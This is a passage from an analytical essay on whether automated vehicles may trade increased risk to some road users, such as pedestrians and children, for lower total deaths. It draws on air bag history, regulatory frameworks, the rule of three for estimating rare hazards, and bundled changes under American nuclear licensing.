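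In practice, the groups overlap, since most people who ride in cars also walk. If an automated fleet lowers the risk to car occupants by *a* deaths per kilometre and raises the risk to pedestrians by *b*, a person who rides *D* kilometres a year and walks *W* is safer as long as

*a* × *D* > *b* × *W*

Suppose *a* is 2 deaths per billion km and *b* is 10. The yearly risk of death falls by 15 in a million for someone who rides 10,000 km a year in a car and walks 500 km. It rises by 15 in a million for someone who walks 1,500 km and never rides in a car. Many of the people whose risk rises would be those who cannot drive or afford a car.

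### The Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks tests

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes an example from the traffic researcher Noah Goodall. He suggests that an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though 900 fewer people die in total.

Goodall's vehicle fails one of economists' two standard tests for a change like this and passes the other. It fails the Pareto test, which requires that a change make somebody better off and nobody worse off, because pedestrians are worse off. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. At the British value of £1.65 million for preventing a death, occupants gain £1.65 billion and pedestrians lose £165 million.

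Write *N*ᵍ for the number of people in group *g*, and *r*ᵍ and *r*ᵍ′ for the risk to each of them before and after the change. Applied to groups, the Pareto test requires

*r*ᵍ′ ≤ *r*ᵍ for every *g*, with at least one group safer

while the Kaldor-Hicks test, if everyone places the same value on a given reduction in risk, requires only

Σ *N*ᵍ × *r*ᵍ′ < Σ *N*ᵍ × *r*ᵍ

A plain global criterion, such as the one in the French decree on guided transport, works much like the Kaldor-Hicks test and does not protect each group. Comparing each hazard separately does not fully solve this problem, because the number of collisions with pedestrians could stay the same while the victims changed from adults to children.

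The Kaldor-Hicks test is weak because the compensation is hypothetical. Money can make up for a small increase in risk, but it cannot compensate a pedestrian who has died. The winners could, however, compensate pedestrians by making them safer. If a levy on automated cars funded enough road crossings to prevent 100 pedestrian deaths, the exchange would satisfy both tests, provided that the crossings protected the same pedestrians the cars put at greater risk. A developer who argues that the gains are large enough to compensate for the losses should therefore have to explain why no one is compensating the losers.

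The Pareto test has the opposite weakness, because it can block almost anything. A seat belt occasionally traps a driver in a burning car, so seat belts fail if the test is based on who eventually dies. The test works better when it is based on the risks people face before anyone knows who will be hurt. But if it applied to every individual, one person living beside the only junction that became more dangerous could block a change that helped a whole country. Regulators who want to use the test must apply it to groups, and the result then depends on how they define the groups.

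### Hansson's condition and the cost of refusing

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a condition that falls between these two tests. He argued that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Hansson rules out using a person's exposure to risk only for other people's benefit, but a single exposure does not have to benefit the person who faces it. Drivers, for example, each accept danger from the others in return for being able to drive. A pedestrian without a car can benefit too, since the same roads carry buses, ambulances and food deliveries. Goodall's vehicle might meet the condition if pedestrians got something substantial in return, such as cheap rides or safer crossings.

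The condition is hard to apply because someone must decide how much the system includes. If it includes everything modern transport makes possible, nearly everyone benefits and the condition forbids very little, but if it includes only one software update, the condition is almost as strict as the Pareto test. Hansson's requirement that the system be equitable helps, because it stops a developer from using the general benefits of roads to justify exposing one group to an unusually large share of the danger. People can still disagree about what share is fair.

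Someone who thinks only the total should count would reply that refusing the exchange also has victims. If a regulator bans Goodall's vehicle, 1,000 occupants die who would have lived, and each of them matters as much as each of the 100 pedestrians. The pedestrians are easier to picture because the new technology kills them, while the occupants die in ordinary crashes that nobody connects with the ban. A person who didn't know whether they would be an occupant or a pedestrian would also have good reason to choose the lower total.

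This reply is convincing when different people lose each time. If a city makes dozens of changes and each puts different people at more risk, almost everyone is likely to be safer after all of them. The reply is much less convincing when pedestrians lose repeatedly, because they know they are pedestrians and no later change makes up for their losses.

Both sides also tend to treat the trade-off as fixed, assuming that saving 1,000 occupants must result in 100 pedestrian deaths. With American air bags, the ratio of deaths caused to lives saved changed.

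### Air bags and children

Frontal air bags became common in American cars in the 1990s. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), they had saved an estimated 28,244 lives by 1 January 2009 and killed 296 people, or about 95 lives saved for each death. The deaths were usually in minor or moderate crashes that the victims would otherwise have survived, and 191 of the 296 people killed were children.

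First-generation air bags put children at extra risk, partly to protect adults who were not wearing seat belts. An air bag inflates in less than a twentieth of a second, and the first generation did so with the same force for everyone. Children slid forward toward the bag when the driver braked, and a rear-facing infant seat put a baby's head right next to it. The force was so great partly because the regulator's crash test required manufacturers to protect an unbelted dummy when a car hit a rigid barrier at 30 mph, so the bag had to fill fast enough to stop a large, unbelted adult.

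#### Measuring the transfer

Many car models had an air bag for the driver several years before they had one for the passenger. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, used this delay to measure the effect on children under 13. He compared the number of children killed in the front passenger seats in frontal crashes with the number of drivers killed beside them. In vehicles without a passenger air bag, 270 children and 297 drivers died, a ratio of 0.91. In vehicles with a first-generation passenger bag, 348 children and 261 drivers died, a ratio of 1.33. The bags raised children's risk of death by 47 per cent, with a plausible range of 17 to 85 per cent.

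If the ratio had stayed at 0.91, about 237 children would have died instead of 348. Air bags had saved about 16,905 drivers and adult or teenage passengers by the end of 2004, so the extra 111 child deaths made almost no difference to the total.

The effect also varied greatly with age.

| Age of child | Change in risk of death in a frontal crash |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | +208% |
| 1 to 5 | +129% |
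| 6 to 10 | +37% |
| 11 to 12 | −51% |

The increase for children aged 6 to 10 could be due to chance, but the other three changes are statistically significant. A regulator would have found a large benefit if it had treated all passengers as a single group, but harm if it had treated all children as one, and would then have missed the benefit to 11- and 12-year-olds.

Kahane found that passenger air bags nearly doubled the risk even for children aged 1 to 5 who were in a safety seat or belt. The danger therefore can't be blamed mainly on parents, even though about three-quarters of the children killed by the bags were unrestrained or improperly restrained. Small children also had not chosen where to sit.

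#### Changing the exchange

In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 1,664 people and killed 51. On the passenger side alone, they had saved 164 people and killed 32, all but one of them children. More children would have died if passenger air bags had stayed as they were, but removing them all would have led to about five other deaths for each one it prevented.

The regulator found other ways to reduce the risk from air bags. In March 1997, it let manufacturers replace the barrier crash test with a gentler sled test, which allowed them to fit less forceful bags. It had already permitted switches for turning off the passenger bag in new vehicles with no usable back seat, and later that year it allowed dealers to fit switches for other people at particular risk. It also joined carmakers, insurers and safety groups in a campaign to move children into the back seat. NHTSA's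 *Special Crash Investigations*, a later review of the episode, reports that the share of parents who thought it was safe for a child of 8 or under to ride in front of an air bag fell from 78 per cent in 1996 to 18 per cent by 2002.

The weaker bags could have transferred risk back to adults. Before the change, the regulator thought deaths among unbelted adults might rise by as much as 16 per cent. Such a shift would have been easier to justify than the original transfer, because most of those adults could have protected themselves by wearing belts. But Kahane found no significant change for drivers or for passengers aged 13 and over. Children's risk of death in frontal crashes was 45 per cent lower than with the first-generation bags, enough to undo the earlier harm.

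Passengers aged 70 and over may still have been worse off with the new bags. Their risk in frontal crashes was 15 per cent higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and older drivers showed no similar effect. Kahane also examined many subgroups, so at least one was likely to look worse by chance. Even so, a regulator that wanted to avoid transferring risk between groups would have had reason to keep monitoring older passengers.

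In 2000, the regulator went further and required "advanced" air bags, phased in from 2003, that reduce the danger to children and small adults. Some switch off when a child is in the seat, while others inflate with less force. Manufacturers must test them with dummies representing a 12-month-old infant, a 3-year-old, a 6-year-old and a small woman. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths from air bags of this kind in low- or moderate-speed crashes. NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags have saved more than 50,000 lives over 30 years.

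In 1996, comparing total deaths with and without air bags would have correctly favoured keeping them. But it would have given little reason to redesign them, because the number of children a redesign could save was tiny compared with the number of adults air bags were already saving. Separate figures for children showed where a better design was needed. That design still took years to develop and fit, and more than 150 children died in the meantime.

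### Koopman and Widen's argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They also want developers to avoid risk transfers.

In one of their hypothetical examples, automated vehicles cut total deaths by half, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Suppose human drivers killed 100 people a year in some region, including one such child, and automated vehicles would kill 50, all of them such children. The overall balance would be strongly positive, but the danger to those children would be 50 times as great. They admit that such an extreme pattern is unlikely, but use it to show that a lower total alone cannot make an outcome acceptable.

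They are most concerned about groups that are already vulnerable, such as children, older people, pedestrians, road workers and people with disabilities. Their concern extends to people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing, whom a vision system could plausibly fail to recognise if it had seen too few of them in training. If the group was small, the added risk to its members would hardly change the total.

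Koopman and Widen also identify a transfer of risk over time. If a company releases immature vehicles to learn from their mistakes, today's road users face more risk for the benefit of future ones. This weakens the case for early deployment when the first vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers, but not when they are already somewhat safer for every group, because then no group faces more risk today.

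If early vehicles lower the total risk but not everyone's risk, Koopman and Widen expect people to react badly to any pattern of deaths that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost. The air bag case supports their view that such patterns are worth looking for. It gives less support to delaying a product until every pattern is gone, because first-generation air bags saved thousands of adults while engineers worked on better ones.

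Much of their argument is a prediction that the public will not accept risk transfers, and they offer little direct evidence for it. They cite a survey by Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. That result concerns how low people want the total risk to be, not how they want the remaining risk shared. Public acceptance is also an unreliable guide to fairness, because people may accept a transfer to a group they dislike or rarely think about.

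Their final recommendation, which is less strict than the Pareto test, is that developers should minimise risk transfer in general and allow no net transfer to disadvantaged or vulnerable groups. A small increase in risk might therefore be acceptable for healthy adults in large cars, but it would not be for wheelchair users.

### What official bodies require

#### The European Commission's expert group

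The strictest position is in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), a report by an independent group advising the European Commission. Its first recommendation is that no category of road user should face a higher risk of harm, even if total harm falls. Goodall's vehicle does not meet this standard, which is the Pareto test applied to categories of road user.

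How much the recommendation protects people depends on which categories the regulator uses. If these were only pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle occupants, first-generation air bags would have passed, because occupants as a whole were much safer. The added risk to infants would have shown up only if infants had their own category. But if a regulator checked hundreds of very small categories, some would appear to show increased risk by chance.

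The group's fifth recommendation is that automated vehicles should help correct existing inequalities as well as preventing new ones. For example, a car might leave cyclists more room than the average human driver does. This could occasionally conflict with the first recommendation. If the extra caution led to more sudden braking, occupants might face more rear-end crashes.

European road safety institutes had taken a similar view two years earlier. FERSI's *Safety through automation* (2018) included the principle that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists must also benefit from automation, so leaving them exactly as safe as before would not be enough. Waymo's crash record so far appears to meet this principle for all three groups.

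#### The German Ethics Commission

Rule 9 of Germany's 2017 rules bans offsetting victims once an accident has become unavoidable. It is easy to misread this as a ban on risk transfer. According to *Guidance notes on automated driving published*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the system may not rank people by their characteristics or set numbers of potential victims against one another in an unavoidable accident. For instance, a car could not choose to hit an old man to spare a young one.

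The rule allows some general programming to reduce the number of people hurt. Bird & Bird describe this programming as a duty, while Koopman and Widen read the commission as accepting that it may sometimes be justified. It seems to differ from forbidden offsetting because it lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be. But the commission also ruled out sacrificing people not involved in creating the risk, so a car should not swerve into a bystander on the pavement to save its four passengers.

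Rule 9 does not cover the overall pattern of crashes. Goodall's vehicle could kill more pedestrians without ever choosing a victim, because its sensors were worse at detecting them in the dark. It could therefore obey rule 9 while satisfying the positive risk balance in rule 2. The commission also wanted developers to minimise the risk to vulnerable road users, which would count against such a vehicle, but this does not amount to a ban on any increase.

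#### The United Kingdom

In their 2022 joint report on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended avoiding transfers of risk to vulnerable groups, as Koopman and Widen note.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed, does not include such a limit in its central safety test. It requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim concerns only the total risk. The first might help pedestrians indirectly, because a careful driver does not routinely fail to notice people in the dark, but a developer could try to meet it by averaging across all situations.

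Protection for particular groups therefore depends mainly on the statement of principles, which can go further than the two aims. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the statement in June 2025. A principle that no group of road users should face a higher risk would bring Britain close to the European expert group's position. Without such a principle, Goodall's vehicle could meet the aim of safer roads.

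### How people want risk distributed

Surveys suggest that many people would give up some lives for a fairer distribution. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints* (1996), Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two cancer screening programmes with the same budget. One could test everyone and prevent 1,000 deaths. The other used a better, more expensive test that could reach only half the population but would prevent 1,100 deaths. Fifty-six per cent of 568 prospective jurors chose the programme that covered everyone, as did 53 per cent of 74 medical ethicists and 41 per cent of 73 experts in medical decision-making.

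Neither programme made anyone worse off than before, so the choice between them is not quite a risk transfer. People who reject an unequal benefit might object even more to an added danger. But the gap of 100 lives in 1,100 is much smaller than in Goodall's example, where refusing the exchange means 900 more deaths, and some of the same people might accept the exchange to prevent that many.

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys of Americans about unavoidable crashes. In one, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car that would minimise deaths and one that would protect its passengers. The median ratings were 19 and 50 respectively.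 Buyers' preferences could therefore lead manufacturers to transfer risk to pedestrians, even if the same buyers think this is wrong.

People may be less selfish about small risks than about certain death. In *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Krügel and Uhl had a representative sample of Germans decide how an automated car should position itself in everyday traffic situations. Participants were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. These situations are closer than certain-death dilemmas to the choices developers make, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way. However, people may accept less risk on a real road than they do in a survey.

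## Why the decreases are easier to measure than the increases

Whether a regulator compares totals or groups, it needs to know how much each hazard has grown or shrunk. It usually knows far more about the hazards that have shrunk. Crashes at intersections injure people every day, so police have long records of them, and a fleet that avoids them soon has a noticeably lower crash rate. A hazard that a new system introduces has no such record, and years may pass before it first kills someone.

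Even a decrease is hard to measure when the accidents are rare. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant result. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury over the same distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 30 per cent chance of having none.

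### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death from a particular hazard. If each mile carries the same small chance *r* of such a death, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect another, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *r* is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug researchers use it when a side effect they were looking for has not appeared in a trial.

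In a hypothetical example, human driving causes 10 deaths per billion miles. A new system cuts the rate of these known types of death to 5, but it may also introduce a hazard that has not yet killed anyone.

| Miles without a death from the new hazard | Upper bound, deaths per billion miles | Gain of 5 minus the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 30 | −25 |
| 300 million | 10 | −5 |
| 600 million | 5 | 0 |
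| 1 billion | 3 | +2 |

After 100 million miles without a death from the new hazard, its true death rate could still be six times the rate at which the system saves lives. The fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without such a death to bring the upper bound on the hazard's death rate down to the rate at which the system saves lives.

Kalra and Paddock's RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, applies the same reasoning to all road deaths. To show that driverless cars were at least as safe as American drivers, who had 10.9 deaths per billion miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* similarly estimates about 20 years for Waymo at 50,000 rides a week. Waymo then grew much faster and passed 271 million miles by June 2026,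 still less than half of what the earlier invented fleet needs.

A single death sharply increases the mileage needed. With exact limits, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two, so the invented fleet would need about 950 million or 1.26 billion miles, respectively, to reach a bound of 5. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises mileage estimates by RAND, the driver-assistance company Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for very small numbers of crashes.

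### What a clean record does and does not show

A bound of 30 deaths per billion miles means that a fleet with a higher rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of driving 100 million miles without a death from the new hazard. That record is compatible with a true rate of 30, 3 or zero, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate.

The record's value also depends on how thoroughly investigators looked for harm. When a study reports no events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. If investigators would recognise only half the deaths from a new hazard, perhaps because they miss those in delayed ambulances, the bound supported by 100 million miles rises from 30 to 60.

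The miles must include the conditions in which the hazard arises. If a tenth of the invented fleet's 100 million miles were driven on rainy nights, the bound for rainy nights would be 300 deaths per billion miles. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar concern about Waymo, whose data they say comes only from pre-mapped urban roads.

#### Adding prior knowledge

Engineers normally know something about a system before it reaches the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious way to use this knowledge. The engineers state only what they can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that they have met a design goal. The method then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

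If the goal is close to zero, the worst case is that the true rate is either at the goal or just above the limit *p* that the engineers want to rule out. With initial confidence *θ*, their confidence after *n* clean miles is roughly

*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*) × e^(−*pn*))

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. Engineers who were 90 per cent confident that their cars met this goal would need 69 million death-free miles, instead of 275 million, to show that the cars were as safe as human drivers. Engineers who were only 10 per cent confident would need 476 million. In the invented example, the 600 million miles would become about 150 million at 90 per cent confidence and just over a billion at 10 per cent.

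This confidence could come from testing a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, or from the record of similar designs. It is much harder to justify for a hazard that nobody has studied.

Software updates can add to the driving required. If a fleet has driven 69 million clean miles and its engineers are certain that the next version is no more dangerous, they need no further miles. If they are 99 per cent sure, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the engineers had 90 per cent confidence that the old version met its goal, but have only an 80 per cent belief that the new version is no worse than the old one.

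### Carrying the uncertainty into the sum

An analyst who enters only the best estimate for each hazard will record 5 fewer deaths for the known types and zero additional deaths for the new one, because nobody has died from it. The total is then 5 fewer deaths, however many miles the fleet has driven.

The decrease is uncertain too. Over 600 million miles, human drivers would cause about six deaths, and the new system would cause about three deaths of the known types. Three deaths over that distance give an upper bound of 13 per billion miles, which is higher than the human rate of 10. The developer therefore cannot confirm from deaths alone that the system halves these deaths, and has to estimate the decrease from injury crashes, which are much more common.

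If the estimated gain from those crashes is 3 to 7 deaths prevented per billion miles, a very cautious analyst could compare the smallest plausible gain with the largest plausible loss. The upper bound on the new hazard would then have to fall to 3 deaths per billion miles, which takes a billion miles of driving to establish. This comparison is too pessimistic because both estimates are unlikely to be at their worst together.

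The analyst can do better by calculating the probability that the loss exceeds the gain. If the error in the gain is normally distributed, and the analyst treats all rates for the new hazard as equally likely before the test, this probability drops to 5 per cent after about 640 million clean miles. Uncertainty about the decrease adds only 40 million miles to the original 600 million, so nearly all the difficulty lies in measuring the increase.

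Adding separate bounds can also exaggerate the risk. If a system has ten possible new hazards and none has killed anyone in 600 million miles, each has an upper bound of 5 deaths per billion miles, and the bounds add up to 50. But because the ten hazards together have caused no deaths, the rule of three also applies to them as a group, and the bound on their combined rate is only 5.

### Failures that affect a whole fleet

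The rule of three treats each mile as a separate trial, which is reasonable for crashes that depend on local circumstances, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. It doesn't work for crashes caused by something that affects many cars at once, such as a power cut, an overloaded mobile network or a defective software update. Koopman and Widen warn that a bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, which would undermine forecasts that assume random, independent failures.

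Suppose the invented fleet drives its 600 million miles in a year and installs 12 updates, none of which kills anyone. This gives us 12 trials of whether an update is deadly, rather than 600 million. The upper bound on the chance that an update is deadly is 22 per cent. (The rule of three, which is less accurate for so few trials, gives 25 per cent.) If a deadly update would kill ten people before the company withdrew it, the record is compatible with as many as 12 × 0.22 × 10 ≈ 26 deaths a year, or 44 per billion miles, compared with the bound of 5 per billion from the ordinary calculation.

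Doubling the fleet would double the distance driven between updates, but it would provide no more evidence about how often updates are defective, and each defective update could kill twice as many people. Installing each update on one car in twenty for the first week would help more. If the defect appeared in that week, the expected toll would be half a death instead of ten.

### Hazards missing from the list

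A hazard that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total, as if the analyst had given it a rate of zero with no uncertainty. This penalises careful developers. A developer who lists a possible new hazard after 100 million miles without a death from it has to allow for up to 30 deaths per billion miles, while one who overlooked it allows for none.

A partial remedy is to add a line for all unlisted hazards and apply the rule of three to it. This requires investigating every death connected with the fleet, including those that fit no existing category.

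Counting all deaths together also avoids the need for a complete list. If nobody died from any cause in 300 million miles, the upper bound on the total would be 10 deaths per billion miles, which matches the human rate in the invented example. But a system that really caused 5 deaths per billion miles would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Most systems twice as safe as human drivers would therefore fail this test and need many more miles.

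### Predicting deaths from milder events

Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of testing could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, if none occurred. Deaths could be estimated by multiplying the number of mild crashes by human drivers' ratio of fatal to mild crashes, but only if that ratio also holds for automated vehicles.

The difficulty is that mild and fatal crashes happen in different places and to different people. Only 0.3 per cent of the American crash records analysed in *CHOIR* (2026) are fatal. The average speed limit is 44.6 mph in the no-injury records and 55.5 mph in the fatal ones, while the rural share rises from 26 to 57 per cent and the share of motorcycle riders from 0.2 to 20 per cent.

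The fall in total crashes could mislead a developer about the fall in fatal ones. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 100 slow crashes, of which 0.1 per cent are fatal, and 10 fast ones, of which 2 per cent are fatal. An automated system prevents 80 of the slow crashes and none of the fast ones. Crashes fall by 73 per cent, but expected fatal crashes fall by only 27 per cent, from 0.30 to 0.22.

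Engineers can estimate harm better by using the physics of each collision. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes models built from accident data that estimate the probability of injury from how suddenly a vehicle's speed changes. If a collision has a 10 per cent chance of injuring someone in one car and, independently, a 20 per cent chance in the other, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 per cent. This works well for a rear-end crash, whatever caused it. The models would have missed much of the harm when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, because that harm came after the impact.

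#### Near misses

Near misses are even more common, but *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that the ratio of accidents to near misses is hard to keep stable. Some researchers therefore use extreme value theory. They fit a curve to the closest near misses, such as those with the shortest time left before a collision, and extend it to the point where the vehicles would touch.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one, Anis and colleagues used data from automated vehicles' own sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The method suits familiar conflicts between vehicles. But a car that fails to detect a chain across a driveway will not record a near miss with it, so the cars' data could omit the new hazards.

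### Simulation

Simulation can expose a very unsafe system before it reaches a road. *TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The system crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. However, its planning software received perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the test could not reveal hazards caused by poor detection.

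The simulated traffic also has to be realistic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) makes simulated drivers commit human errors and adjusts the frequency of each error until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. Those statistics, like the ones BMW used as weights, come from crashes involving human drivers, so they are a poor guide to situations that confuse only machines. A simulated crash rate is therefore most reliable for the hazards that developers already understand best, although simulation can still uncover new ones.

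### Expanding in stages

Kalra and Paddock recommend adaptive regulations that change as the technology develops. One option is to limit how quickly a fleet may grow. After *n* miles without a death from a new hazard, the upper bound on that hazard's rate is 3/*n* deaths per mile, so another *n* miles at that rate would cause three deaths. A regulator that lets total mileage double at each stage therefore keeps the worst plausible toll of each stage at about three deaths, whether the fleet goes from 100 to 200 million miles or from one to two billion. This limit does not cover defective updates, which need their own limits.

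Monitoring also needs a comparison group, because some accidents would happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes how researchers monitored a painkiller after its approval, with a plan to follow 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases even if the drug was harmless, so they also followed patients who had not taken it. For a driverless fleet, the comparison group would be modern cars with human drivers on the same roads in the same months.

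### Whether to wait for more evidence

According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, deploying autonomous vehicles before they are nearly perfect could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This finding comes from a model that Kalra and Groves (2017) describe in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*.

A regulator has to decide before it knows how safe automated cars are. If human driving results in 10 deaths per billion miles, it would take about 24 billion miles to show from deaths alone that a fleet was 10 per cent safer, using Kalra and Paddock's approximation. Requiring this proof would in effect ban the cars, but if the regulator accepted weaker evidence, it might allow cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. Koopman and Widen argue for caution by citing the 2018 death in automated vehicle testing, which happened after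 far fewer miles than human drivers average per death.

In the invented fleet example, waiting can be the wrong choice even when the bound is high. After 100 million clean miles, the fleet's developer wants to expand to 10 billion miles a year. If the new hazard does not exist, a year's delay means 50 deaths that expansion would have prevented. If the hazard's rate is 30 per billion miles, a year of expansion causes a net increase of 250 deaths. Expansion therefore leads to fewer expected deaths than waiting if the chance of the bad case is below one in six. A regulator who initially thought the two cases equally likely would put that chance at about 5 per cent after the clean record, and should allow expansion. One who initially thought the bad case 90 per cent likely would still put it at 31 per cent, and should wait.

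Few regulators would have to choose between these extremes. If the rate were 30, another 100 million miles would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one death from the new hazard. A short additional stage would therefore greatly reduce the chance of a large mistake while giving up a small part of the benefit.

The public debate about robotaxis involves the same uncertainty. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, points to mistakes that people would not make, such as driving into floodwater or through a crime scene where police have drawn their guns. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that he should ask how often these mistakes happen compared with the human errors the cars avoid.

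The available injury data clearly favour Waymo, but the data on deaths from a rare new hazard are much weaker. Even if a particular hazard had killed nobody in Waymo's 271 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 11 per billion miles, about the same as the American rate for all road deaths in Kalra and Paddock's study.

### What an offset claim should state

A developer who claims that one hazard offsets another should give an interval for the change in each hazard, including those with no recorded harm. For example, after a billion miles, the developer of the invented fleet might report that it prevents 4 to 6 deaths of known types per billion miles and adds 0 to 3 from new hazards. Even at the worst end of both intervals, the fleet would save a net one life per billion miles.

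The developer should also fix a margin in advance. The methoxyflurane study's planned comparison used a ratio of 1.05, so the drug would count as no worse than the alternatives only if the data ruled out a rate of liver problems more than 5 per cent higher. The fleet's developer might require at least one fewer death per billion miles even in the worst case, a requirement the figures above just meet.

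Finally, the developer should say what observation would make it withdraw the claim. Here, one death from a new hazard would be enough, because it would raise the upper bound from 3 to 4.7, above the smallest plausible gain of 4. Bringing the bound back to 3 would then take about 580 million more miles without such a death. The developer should also define in advance which deaths count as coming from a new hazard, and let an outside investigator classify them. Otherwise, it could protect the claim by assigning the first such death to a familiar category.

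## Rules that limit which increases may be offset

A regulator who cannot measure a new hazard accurately can still limit how much of it a developer may add. American nuclear regulation, medical device standards and the EU's AI Act address total risk, but they also restrict how a developer may reach an acceptable total, as French rail guidance does with collective accidents. American vehicle law addresses total risk in one procedure and single hazards in another.

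### Bundled changes at American nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant operates under a set of requirements and commitments called its licensing basis. An owner that wants to change these, for example by testing a pump less often, can use a model of possible accidents and their frequencies to argue that the change is safe. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the third revision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how the commission's staff judge such requests, though an owner may propose a different approach.

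The staff look at how often the reactor core is damaged and how often an accident releases a large amount of radioactive material before emergency services can protect people nearby. The limits on these frequencies are per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

| Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers the change without requiring the plant's total |
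| Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for releases |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A change has to meet the limits for both frequencies. A decrease always meets them, but the NRC also accepts small net increases, which GAME does not. The NRC treats the figures as approximate. It also expects the decision to take account of earlier changes, because otherwise an owner could make a hundred changes, each adding just under one in a million, and raise the plant's risk by almost 1 in 10,000.

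#### Offsets within a bundle

An owner can put several changes into one "combined change request", so that a decrease in risk from one change offsets an increase from another. Suppose an owner adds a backup generator and wants to test its cooling-water pumps less often. The table gives invented frequencies of core damage per million reactor-years.

| Cause of core damage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
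| Loss of electrical power | 12 | 7 |
| Loss of cooling water | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Everything else | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 30 | 28 |

The total falls, so the bundle meets the numerical limit for core damage, but loss of cooling water grows from less than 2 per cent of the total to an eighth. Under NRC guidance, a bundle should not turn a minor contributor into a significant one, increase the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, or create significant new ones. An owner can therefore add risk only to accidents that contribute little and will still contribute little afterwards. A limit on the total alone is much more lenient, because a small reduction elsewhere can offset an increase in a rare hazard.

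The changes in a bundle should also be related, for instance by affecting the same system, safety function or accident sequences. The generator and the pump tests might not qualify, although the NRC may still accept unrelated changes. The NRC's stated concern is accuracy, because changes can interact, as when a pump needs electricity from the new generator. The owner must therefore explain how the model represents these links.

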